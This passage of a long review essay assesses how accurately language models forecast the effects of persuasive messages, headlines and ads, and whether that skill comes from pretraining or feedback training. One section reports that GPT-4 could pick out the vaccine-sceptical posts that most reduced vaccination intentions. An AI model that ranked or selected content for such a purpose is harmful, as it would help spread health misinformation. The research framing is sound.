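| Abortion, message 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Abortion, message 3 | 3 | 2 |

Across all six messages, the correlation is 0.95, almost entirely because the model correctly predicted that people are easier to persuade about zoning than about abortion. Within each experiment, the correlation is −0.5 and the forecasts put only one of the three pairs of messages in the right order, so a campaign against the zoning rule would do better to choose its message at random than to use the forecasts.

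The share of correctly ordered pairs is misleading in the same way. It is 73% across all 15 pairs because the nine that compare a zoning message with an abortion message are all in the correct order.

Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the correlation within each experiment and averaging the results. They can also subtract each experiment's average forecast from its forecasts, and its average measured effect from its measured effects, before pooling. The unadjusted pooled correlation would suit a foundation deciding which issue to campaign on, but it doesn't measure skill at choosing between messages.

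The main archive of Ashokkumar and colleagues contains 469 effects from 70 experiments on many subjects, so a correlation across all of them partly reflects how well the model predicts which experiments will have large effects. They also have an archive of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many treatments aimed at the same outcome. A correlation within a megastudy is much closer to what a campaign needs when choosing a message.

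### When a simulation is evidence about people

Researchers often want to use simulated respondents where no human results exist. They might first show that the model's answers match people's in some experiments, then assume that they will match in others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this heuristic validation. To show a match, researchers might compare the direction or size of effects, or test whether readers can tell simulated answers from real ones.

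Any of these can be misleading. Hullman and colleagues cite Cui, Li and Zhou's (2025) replication of 156 experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. A model that predicts that nearly everything will work will get the direction of most real effects right.

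Realistic answers are not enough either. Hullman and colleagues explain that small errors can badly distort an estimate if they are related to the thing being estimated. For a persuasive effect,

error in the forecast effect = average error with the message − average error without it.

Suppose simulated support is 1 point too high among people who read a message and 1 point too low in the control group. These errors average zero, but they make the difference between the groups 2 points too large, so a true effect of 2 points would be forecast as 4.

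Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem when they used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate interventions. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers missed each person's real answers by about 24 to 26 points, nearly as good as two standard statistical methods fitted to human data, which missed by 23.0 and 23.7. But the models' errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large as those of the statistical methods, at roughly 9 points compared with 4.

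Countries where the model's answers were more realistic did not reliably have more accurate predictions of effects. The rank correlation between the error in the answers and the error in the predicted effects was only 0.10.

Li and Ji also tried choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers for the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The chosen prompt, which included examples of answers from similar people, made the forecast effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. The error in Claude 3 Haiku's forecasts of pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Newer models may do better, but the method would still be risky because the control group's answers contain no information about a message's effect.

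Some of the errors came from treating behaviour as if it followed from attitudes. The correlation between belief in climate change and pro-environmental action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. It rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values and beliefs to actions. Li and Ji also rewrote some of the interventions to argue the opposite. The forecasts for attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the forecasts for action showed no consistent pattern. This check needs no human data, and a model that fails it should not be trusted to forecast that outcome.

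Hullman and colleagues argue that simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if two conditions hold. First, the experiments must not have been in the model's training data, because the model might then repeat their results. Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The second condition is very hard to confirm without human data, and a researcher with enough data to confirm it would have little need for the simulation.

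Researchers can still learn how accurate a model is on a defined set of messages. For example, a campaign with 200 draft messages could test a random 40 on people, then use 20 of the results to choose a prompt and the other 20 to measure the model's accuracy with that prompt. Because the 40 are a random sample, the measured accuracy is an unbiased estimate for all 200. It would be weak evidence of the model's accuracy on next year's messages about a different issue, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends a fresh check against human results for each hypothesis and model.

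### Combining forecasts with human data

Statistical calibration, the alternative that Hullman and colleagues prefer for drawing firm conclusions, uses human answers to correct the model's errors. In one version, called prediction-powered inference, researchers survey some people and have the model predict those people's answers. The model also predicts the answers of a much larger set of profiles from the same population. The combined estimate is

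H − λ(M₁ − M₂),

where H is the average human answer, M₁ is the average prediction for the people surveyed and M₂ is the average prediction for the larger set. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it is close to 0 when the predictions are useless.

Suppose 200 people read a message and their support averages 52 out of 100. The model's predictions average 60 for those people and 63 for 10,000 other profiles. This suggests that the 200 people happen to be slightly less supportive than the larger group, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate rises to 52 − 0.5 × (60 − 63) = 53.5. The model overestimates the 200 people's support by 8 points, but this error cancels in the subtraction as long as it is about the same in both sets of predictions.

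van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend this idea to randomized experiments. Researchers have predictions for everyone in the experiment but collect real answers from only some of them. Van Loon and Kanopka derive several estimates of the average effect that remain unbiased however bad the predictions are, and provide software that helps researchers decide how much to spend on human answers and how much on predictions. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) pursues the same goal for significance tests, which should benefit from good predictions without being misled by bad ones.

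So far the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another project, on two large social surveys, gained up to 14%.

If the correlation between predicted and actual answers across individuals is r, then n people plus unlimited predictions are about as informative as n / (1 − r²) people without predictions. A 14% gain in effective sample size corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35, and would reduce the number of people needed per group to detect a 1-point effect from 39,000 to about 34,000. Asking people for their opinion beforehand works the same way, but can reduce the number to about 7,500.

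This correlation is also separate from the one used to score forecasts of messages. A model that ranks messages perfectly may still be unable to predict which individuals support the policy. Its forecasts would then be excellent for choosing a message but wouldn't help measure the message's effect more precisely.

A campaign that only wants to choose which messages to test doesn't need calibrated forecasts. It could have a model rank 100 drafts and then test the top five on people. The model only has to choose better than the campaign would have without it, and the human test will show which of the top five are weak. Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are less precise than they look, so the 5th message may be no better than the 20th. The campaign also can't find a strong message that the model ranked near the bottom unless it tests a few low-ranked drafts too.

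## Forecasts compared with survey experiments and megastudies

A campaign that lets a model choose which drafts to test needs the model to rank messages better than the campaign's staff would. The largest test of this skill, by Ashokkumar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. They gathered 70 US survey experiments with nationally representative samples, covering 119,330 participants and 469 effects. GPT-4 forecast each effect by answering as simulated respondents in every condition.

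The original researchers preregistered all 70 experiments, meaning they publicly recorded their plans before collecting data. Journals tend to favour significant results, so an archive of published successes would overstate the accuracy of a model that predicts every treatment will work. But Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed this archive in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found that 93 of the 156 comparisons the original researchers had hypotheses about were not statistically significant.

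GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they were about twice as large as the real effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in a 2024 preprint of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a slightly different set of 476 effects. Shao and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 hypothesized comparisons in the newer archive. Correlations were also high for experiments whose results were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended.

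A pooled forecast is the average of many people's guesses. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, so a pooled forecast usually beats most of the individual ones and is harder to match than a typical person's. Broockman and colleagues found that political practitioners barely beat chance, but they tested people on short political messages, whose effects probably differ much less than the effects in a broad archive.

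People and models also make partly different mistakes. As Bickley notes, Ashokkumar and colleagues got more accurate forecasts by combining GPT-4's with people's than from either alone. If two sets of forecasts each have a correlation of r with the results and a correlation of c with each other, their average (after putting both on the same scale) has a correlation of

r × √(2 / (1 + c)).

If r is 0.4 and c is 0.5, combining the two sets raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.46. If c were 1, the second set would add nothing.

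Pooling 70 unrelated experiments can inflate the correlation. So can including treatments much blunter than a campaign message, such as changing whether a person in a story committed a crime. Correlations are lower in other collections of experiments. Hullman and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.5 for Cui, Li and Zhou's replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management.

### How far the predicted sizes can be trusted

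The exaggeration is easy to reduce. In the preprint, multiplying every forecast by 0.56 cut the typical error from 10.9 percentage points to 5.3. Part of that improvement would occur even if the forecaster were right on average, because the largest forecasts tend to be those that happened to be too high.

An error of 5.3 points is still more than twice the average effect of the 2018 campaign ads in the Swayable archive, which was 2.3 points. GPT-4's errors are probably smaller for weak treatments, but a campaign should not rely on the model's forecasts to distinguish an ad with a half-point effect from one with a two-point effect.

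Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4's forecasts with a baseline that predicts no effect for any treatment. The original forecasts had only 10% less squared error than the baseline. After the forecasts for each experiment were rescaled by a multiplier estimated from the other experiments, they had 66% less error than the baseline.

A popular way to validate simulations is to count how many simulated effects match the human ones. In this comparison, two effects matched if they were within 0.2 standard deviations of each other, after allowing for uncertainty in both. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 human results. Predicting zero every time would have matched 72, because so many of the real effects were small.

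The other 84 comparisons, where predicting zero fails, provide the evidence that GPT-4 has some skill. GPT-4 matched 16 of them, while a simulation that produced only noise would have matched between one and two. If a researcher reported 58 matches without this comparison, readers could not tell whether they reflected forecasting skill or the fact that most treatments do little.

Newer models don't necessarily exaggerate effects as much. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the preregistered plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only papers whose results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff.

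OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. Its squared error was 47% lower than that of predicting zero every time. For Astra and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, each increase of 0.10 standard deviations in the forecast corresponded to an increase of about 0.09 in the measured effect, so their forecasts needed much less scaling down than GPT-4's.

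These results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the newer models, because Vivalt used different experiments and asked for forecasts in a different way. Most of the treatments were economic interventions rather than messages, and well-documented studies may be easier to forecast. As with the *Nature* archive, a model could also do well by predicting which studies would have large effects.

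Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors. The ranges could help someone choose what to test, since a treatment with an uncertain but possibly large effect may deserve a trial more than one that is sure to be mediocre. Choosing the top tenth of treatments by the upper end of the range instead of the average forecast would change between 21% and 40% of the choices. However, the upper end may be high only because the planned trial is small and its result will be noisy.

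A recent model can also underestimate an effect. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate 4,003 Americans from an earlier experiment, in which some participants learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. This raised the real participants' estimates of how widely others share such norms by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 in the simulation. Halving Sonnet's forecast would have made it less accurate. The other four models that answered this question also underestimated the effect. The right correction seems to depend on the model and the kind of experiment.

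### Choosing among treatments with the same aim

The 15 megastudies that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected are a harder test than the 70 experiments, because all the treatments in each megastudy have the same aim. GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with the megastudies' 606 effects than with the effects in the experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

The detailed figures come from the preprint, which covered nine megastudies with 346 effects. The last column of the table shows the share of pairs of effects that the forecasts would rank in the same order as the measurements, calculated from each correlation by assuming that forecasts and measured effects are jointly normal.

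| | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, survey experiments | 0.85 | 82% |
| GPT-4, megastudies with survey outcomes | 0.47 | 66% |
| GPT-4, megastudies in the field | 0.27 | 59% |
| GPT-4, where experts also made forecasts | 0.37 | 62% |
| Experts, same treatments | 0.25 | 58% |

In field megastudies, which measure what people do outside a survey, using GPT-4 to help choose the better of two treatments would be only slightly more reliable than tossing a coin. GPT-4 did better than the experts in the preprint, but the two were comparable in the larger 2026 collection, so that advantage may not be reliable.

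GPT-4's correlation could fall this much without its forecasts becoming any less accurate. Suppose each forecast is the true effect plus a random error. If the true effects have a standard deviation of S and the errors have a standard deviation of e, the correlation between forecasts and true effects is

S / √(S² + e²).

A correlation of 0.85 means that the typical forecast error is 0.62 times the spread of the true effects. If the errors stay the same size but the true effects are only a third as spread out, the correlation falls to 0.47. If they are a sixth as spread out, it falls to 0.26. These two fractions are invented for illustration, but effects probably do vary less within a megastudy than across survey experiments on different subjects. The treatments in a megastudy share a subject, so there are no easy comparisons between subjects, and research teams usually enter only ideas they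 expect to work, which excludes many of the obvious failures.

Sampling error lowers the correlation further, especially when the true effects are close together. Correlations of 0.47 and 0.27 therefore understate how well the forecasts track the true effects, by an amount that depends on how precisely each megastudy estimated those effects.

Forecasting field outcomes brings further problems. Whether a reminder gets someone to an appointment may depend on when it arrives and how far away the clinic is, which aren't in the reminder's text. Models also tend to predict behaviour as if it followed from attitudes, as Li and Ji found with climate interventions.

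Telling the model about this problem did not reliably solve it. Li and Ji added an instruction saying that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. This reduced the error in forecasts of action by about 2 points for an intervention about scientific consensus, barely changed it for one about changing social norms, and increased it by 8 points for one that asked people to imagine their future selves. A general warning can lower forecasts, but the model still has to work out which interventions lead people to act.

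### Picking out harmful posts

Ranking messages can also help someone who wants to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict which existing social media posts about vaccines would most reduce people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In their preprint, GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.49 with the measured reductions in intentions, or 0.96 after adjusting for sampling error.

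The adjusted figure implies that the measurements had a reliability of only about 0.26, meaning that sampling error accounted for nearly three quarters of the measured variation between posts. Even perfect forecasts would be expected to correlate with the measurements at only √0.26, or about 0.51, so GPT-4 did about as well as the data allowed.

The adjusted correlation of 0.96 is too uncertain to show that GPT-4 is a nearly perfect judge of harmful posts, although its forecasts clearly contained useful information. Dividing by 0.51 roughly doubles any error in the original correlation. If chance had raised the original from 0.39 to 0.49, the adjusted correlation should have been 0.76. The reliability is also an estimate. If it were really 0.35, the adjusted correlation would be 0.83, and if it were 0.20, the adjusted correlation would be 1.10, which is impossible.

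The five posts that GPT-4 forecast to be most harmful lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points, a result that doesn't depend on the adjustment. The forecasts did not use the results, so random measurement error could not have affected which posts were picked. Some of the drop may reflect the harm that vaccine-sceptical posts do in general, so the gain from using the forecasts was probably smaller than 2.77 points.

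### Headlines, web pages and advertisements

Companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly show visitors different versions of something and compare what the visitors do. These tests measure real behaviour, but a click on a headline doesn't show that the reader changed their mind. One large public collection, from the news site Upworthy, contains 32,487 headline tests from January 2013 to April 2015, according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026).

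*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compares models that simply answer a question with models trained on clicks. Jung and An, who both work for the company Sigmine, gave each model two headlines for the same article and checked whether it chose the one that had attracted more clicks. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, while a headline beginning "Batman has PTSD" had a rate of 0.27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the Batman headline.

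| Forecaster | Correct choices, of 2,892 pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small base model, asked directly | 53.7% |
| Word counts, fitted to earlier tests | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked directly | 72.1% |
| Numerical summaries of each headline, fitted to earlier tests | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

One of the best models of 2026 was therefore about as accurate as a simple statistical method trained on past tests. Longer reasoning, repeated votes and worked examples did not help much. Even when Opus 5.5 reasoned at length and voted five times on each pair in a subset of 600, it only matched the better of the two simple methods. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 71.2% of the time even after seeing ten similar pairs with their answers. The trained version of Qwen3-8B shows that the headlines contained much more information about clicks than these models used when prompted.

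Part of the gap arises because the models misjudge what attracts readers. Headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks than alternatives without them, but the untrained Qwen3-8B favoured headlines with question marks. Opus 5.5 recognised the disadvantage but underestimated it by more than half. Jung and An report a similar finding from *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, in which a model's uncorrected answers recovered only 39% of the effect of phrasing a headline as a question.

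All these percentages would be lower for typical pairs of headlines, because Jung and An used only the pair with the clearest difference in each test and dropped the one-third of tests in which no pair differed significantly. Training also helped more for some behaviours than for others. For likes on short videos, Sonnet 5.5 was right 60.6% of the time from the titles alone and the trained model 71.8%, but predicting from video length alone was right 68.6% of the time. No model working only from text predicted watch time much better than chance.

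Simulating a varied audience did not help with headlines either. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) had models score the headlines from 190 Upworthy tests with clear winners. The models scored them three times as each of ten personas with different demographic profiles, and thirty times as a generic reader for comparison.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did better as a generic reader than as the panel. It identified the most-clicked headline 61.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% as the panel, and put about 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 54%, which is hardly better than chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also chose the most-clicked headline more often as a generic reader.

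Maiorano doesn't establish why, and the panel did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit. The profiles might have encouraged the model to exaggerate stereotypes, or the ten people profiled might not have resembled Upworthy's readers. In any case, someone choosing a headline for a broad audience should try the plain question before building a panel.

Web pages seem harder still. In Dooskin (2026), *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from the startup Squoosh, Gemini 3 Flash predicted from screenshots which version had won in each of 330 real tests. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.141, only slightly better than chance.

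In Squoosh's main collection, which came from an agency's case library, 44% of the winners were from tests without a statistically significant difference, so many of them may not have been better at all. Gemini agreed with these results more often than with the statistically significant ones. Dooskin suggests that the model and the people who chose the cases share ideas about good design. If so, a model tested on a library like this could score well by agreeing with professionals, even when visitors don't share their opinion.

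A model that is poor at predicting which messages will do best can still help produce good ones. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model trained on past A/B tests guided an AI system in improving advertisements. Of the 50 ads in the main experiment, the six best were all AI-refined, and the top one got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-made ad. The ad that the predictive model scored highest, however, finished 43rd.

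One bad pick is weak evidence, since a random choice would do that badly 16% of the time. But there is reason to expect bad picks when a system keeps revising ads to raise a predicted score, because it can find wording that the predictor overrates and may produce ads unlike any in the past tests. The revisions can then improve the batch as a whole even if the score is a bad guide to which ad is best. Testing the ads on people solved this problem, because the experiment sent more traffic to the ads that were doing well.

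### Is prediction enough?

Critics of simulated samples often object to treating the answers as if people had given them. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht distinguishes prediction from measurement. An election forecast can be checked against the vote count, so it doesn't matter whether the forecaster talked to any voters. But a poll is supposed to measure what the public thinks, and Recht sees no good reason to believe that a chatbot playing a voter can do that. He also notes that models leave out differences of opinion within groups.

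Other evidence supports this criticism. Recht cites research by Pew, a polling organisation, that found differences between simulated samples and real ones. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", simulations of specific people, did not yet reproduce those people's views.

Recht calls language models excellent for prediction, though, and mentions Vivalt's results. A forecast of persuasion is a prediction, since an experiment can show whether it was right. A model that makes everyone in a group sound alike may still correctly predict that message A will raise the group's average support more than message B. Recht's remaining objection concerns the experiments themselves, since predicting how answers to a survey question will change does not settle what those answers mean.

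The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI can create "illusions of understanding", in which people think they understand more than they do because the output is useful and looks insightful. Bickley applies this warning to these forecasts. A model might rank ten vaccination messages correctly but give a convincing, false explanation of why the best one works. A health agency that used the explanation to write its next ten messages could do worse than one that ignored it.

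A model can rank messages well without understanding them. In Jung and An's study, a model about a thirteenth the size of Qwen3-8B chose the better headline 83.2% of the time after training on clicks, well ahead of Opus 5.5. Such a small model is unlikely to understand readers better than Opus 5.5 does. It had learned which patterns in headlines went with clicks, which was enough to choose between two Upworthy headlines.

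But understanding helps people anticipate when a pattern will stop working. The trained models learned from the readers of one site between 2013 and 2015, most of whom came from social media, so they may be wrong about other readers. Similarly, the features of successful political ads in 2018 were little help in 2020. Bickley expects simulated respondents to be least reliable on new issues, during fast-moving events and for groups with little presence online. A campaign in these situations can still use a model to rank its drafts, but should test more of them on people before trusting the ranking.

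## Whether the skill comes from pretraining

The best-known forecasts of experimental results come from GPT-4, which researchers tested after its feedback training. The forecasts show that a finished assistant can predict people's responses, but not whether it learned to do so before or during that training. This matters for Cotra's argument about raters, which assumes that a model learns what influences people by predicting text, before anyone has rated its answers.

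To show that the skill comes from pretraining, researchers would need evidence for three claims. The first is that the skill doesn't require training on records of how much particular messages persuaded people. The second is that the model predicts results rather than recalling published ones. The third is that base models also have the skill.

The claim about outcomes is the easiest to accept. OpenAI has not disclosed all of GPT-4's training data, but there is no sign that it trained the model on measured persuasive effects. Raters' approval is weak evidence of which vaccination message works on the public. Some persuasion outcomes do appear in ordinary text, though. Posters on Change My View say when a reply has changed their view, and journal articles report the results of persuasion experiments. A model trained on the article about an experiment may be able to repeat the result without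 predicting it.

### Prediction or recall

In a 2024 preprint, Hewitt and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4 was recalling published results. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured effects in studies that were still unpublished, and 0.74 in studies published before its training data ended. Recall should have made it more accurate on the published studies. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 could name each study's authors, and the correlation was 0.69 among studies where it couldn't.

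GPT-4's accuracy is therefore very unlikely to have come mostly from memory. Memory may still have helped with the published studies. The unpublished studies were different experiments and may have been easier to forecast, which would hide any benefit from recall. For example, if a forecaster's errors stay the same size, its correlation rises from 0.74 to 0.90 when the true effects are about 1.9 times as spread out. A model may also recall a study's finding without being able to name its authors, just as people often remember a result but forget who reported it.

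Training data can also contain information about an unpublished study, because researchers give talks, post preregistrations and reuse designs from earlier work. A model trained on about twenty similar experiments may be able to predict the result of the twenty-first. Human experts also forecast by generalizing from similar cases rather than recalling the result, but this would help less with a new issue that nobody has studied.

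Vivalt tested models only on results released after each model's knowledge cutoff. The tests show that models can make useful forecasts without recalling the results, but most of these forecasts were not about messages.

### Older and newer models

Hewitt and colleagues found that accuracy rose from small GPT-3 models to GPT-4. We would expect this if the skill comes from predicting text, since the later models were better at that. But OpenAI also changed the training that followed pretraining, so the trend alone can't show that pretraining was responsible.

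Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose training data both ended in September 2021. The models forecast the results of an experiment in which 7,665 people from 23 countries rated someone who had reacted to an incident at work with or without anger. The ratings covered six characteristics, including competence and warmth. The models predicted how much anger changed each rating for each combination of the person's gender and the participant's, which made 24 effects.

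The average of GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the results, compared with 0.89 for the average of GPT-4's forecasts and 0.87 for the average of 119 researchers' forecasts. GPT-4 is unlikely to have recalled the results, because they were still unpublished. When Lippert and colleagues listed five of the six characteristics and asked for another, the model never supplied the missing one.

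The task was easier than the correlation of 0.89 suggests. Gender mattered little, so most of the variation came from differences between the six characteristics. A forecaster could do well just by knowing how anger generally affects impressions of warmth or self-control. Students in two groups made much worse forecasts individually, but when each group's unaided guesses were averaged, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.84. If the 24 effects amount to about six independent ones, a correlation of 0.89 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.99. The gap between the two models is striking, but it comes from one study, which measured first impressions rather than persuasion.

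Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *SimBench*. They had 45 models predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, on subjects ranging from politics to moral dilemmas. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split across the possible answers scores 0. For example, if 80% of people chose the first of two answers and a model predicted 70%, it would score about 67, because it was off by 10 points and an even split would be off by 30.

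Larger models generally scored higher, and the gain was about the same each time the size doubled. This was true of both base models and assistants, which suggests that pretraining a larger model improves its knowledge of people. The scores were still low, at 15.9 for the best base model and 40.8 for the best assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also measure only how well a model predicts people's answers. Li and Ji's climate study showed that a model can be much better at this than at predicting how a message changes those answers.

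### Base models and the assistants made from them

The most direct test of the claim about base models is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Developers often train these assistants, usually called instruction-tuned models, on example answers as well as raters' judgments, so the comparison shows the combined effect of both.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, assistants with more than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) generally did better than their base models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 as an assistant. Some smaller assistants did worse than their base models, and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 scored −21.4 as an assistant, far worse than an even split.

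Part of the assistants' advantage may come from how the researchers obtained the predictions. They read the base models' probabilities for each answer, but asked the assistants to state percentages. The assistants did substantially worse when the researchers read their probabilities instead. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between emulation and estimation, and finds that base and feedback-trained models have different strengths. An assistant's success at estimation may therefore reflect knowledge that the base model already had but could not easily report. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real population statistics, and there too the assistants matched or beat their base models overall in every model family.

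Instruction tuning improved the SimBench score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as answers became more divided, and base models did better on the most divided questions. This is a concern for forecasting persuasion, since campaigns mostly argue about things people disagree on.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give a formula that helps to explain this. In theory, a common form of feedback training changes the probability of each answer x to

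new probability ∝ base probability × e^(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the answer's reward and β controls how close the model must stay to the base model. Answers that raters like become more common than they are among real people.

Suppose the reward quadruples the odds that a simulated respondent supports a policy, and that the base model is right about both audiences. The figures below are invented.

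| | Base model, control | Base model, message | Assistant, control | Assistant, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly supportive audience | 60% | 64% | 86% | 88% |
| Mostly opposed audience | 20% | 24% | 50% | 56% |

The true effect is 4 points in both audiences, but the assistant forecasts about 2 in one and 6 in the other, which implies an interaction effect that doesn't exist. It would still rank messages correctly within each audience, because multiplying the odds for every message by the same amount preserves their order. The ranking would get worse only if the reward depended on the message, for instance if raters especially liked seeing people agree with scientists.

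Shapira and colleagues also ran the largest direct comparison, in which 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games. Base models did better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. In one game, called "persuasion", a seller who knows whether a product is good sends messages over 20 rounds to a buyer, who decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to work out whether to trust the messages. The game doesn't measure attitude change. The table shows how many pairs each kind of model won.

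| | Base model better | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| Buying game, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Buying game, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Buying game, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that feedback training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, and that this works until players start to bluff and retaliate. A survey experiment with a single message has no history of bluffing or retaliation, so it may be closer to the settings where assistants did better. A long conversation with a persuader might favour base models, but a buying game alone is not enough evidence for that.

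Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, come closer to measuring effects. They asked people and eleven models to judge fictional situations, such as a worker's pay, and randomly varied details such as gender and nationality. This let them estimate how much each detail changed the judgment, as a persuasion experiment estimates the effect of a message. The assistant version of Llama 70B rated wages 0.46 points less fair for women than for men on an 11-point scale, while human respondents showed no significant difference. Human respondents felt more distant from people from mainly Muslim countries, but some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians.

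This tendency to favour marginalised groups was particularly strong in the assistants. If it carries over to persuasion, an assistant playing a voter may be too easily moved by an appeal to fairness. But base models are awkward substitutes because they failed to give a usable answer much more often, for example by listing several options instead of choosing one.

None of these studies compares the two kinds of model at forecasting persuasive effects. There is good evidence that base models contain a lot of information about people, but that they can forecast persuasion is still an inference. Researchers could test it fairly easily by running both versions of an open model on an existing archive of persuasion experiments.

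### What training on outcomes adds

Even if pretraining supplies most of the skill, training on experimental results might improve it. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They trained models on 170 of the experiments to predict each participant's answer from their demographics, the experimental condition and the question, then tested the models on the other 40.

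The table compares Socrates-Qwen-14B, which matched people's answers best among these models, with the model it started from. Distance measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of real answers, so lower is better. Accuracy measures how close the predictions were to each individual's answer.

| | Distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
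| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before this training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

Training reduced the distance by 26%, to 13% below GPT-4o's, but made predictions for individuals less accurate. Both changes make sense if the trained model guessed near the middle of the scale less often. Such guesses are rarely far from any one person's answer, but they don't match the spread of answers across a group. GPT-4o's answers varied less than people's, while those of a smaller Socrates model varied almost exactly as much.

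The study by Kolluri and colleagues provides limited evidence about pretraining, because the models it calls "base" were already instruction-tuned before the researchers trained them further. The researchers also didn't score the models on treatment effects, meaning how much a message changes people's answers. A model that learns the typical answers to a question will predict answers better both with and without a message, but it won't necessarily predict the change better.

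The same problem affects Kolluri and colleagues' most impressive result. When they trained a Llama model on 75% of the conditions in a set of experiments, its distance on the remaining conditions fell by 71%. A campaign that had tested some of its messages and wanted forecasts for the rest would be in a similar position. But most messages barely change people's answers, so a model could do very well on a new message by predicting the same answers as for the old ones. The researchers suggest that models may predict the effects of changing a condition better than they predict how people answer the question in the first place. If so, much of the gain would not help the campaign choose a message.

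Survey training can also remove variation that a forecaster needs. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the World Values Survey always gave the same answer to one question, although people's answers varied substantially. GPT-4o did the same without this training. Both models were right 79% of the time, but uniform answers are of little use for forecasting small effects.

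Training on outcomes has also made models modestly better at writing persuasive text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adding a reward model trained for persuasiveness made leading commercial models 0.63 percentage points more persuasive on average. The gain was larger for open models.

The clearest benefit of further training so far is in choosing headlines. In Jung and An's study, training on clicks took a small base model from barely better than chance to well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The base model's initial score may understate what it knew, since base models are bad at answering questions. But Opus 5.5 is very good at answering them and still did worse than the trained model, so past clicks must have contained a good deal of information that neither pretraining nor feedback training had enabled a model to use.

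## Forecasts for single arguments and conversations

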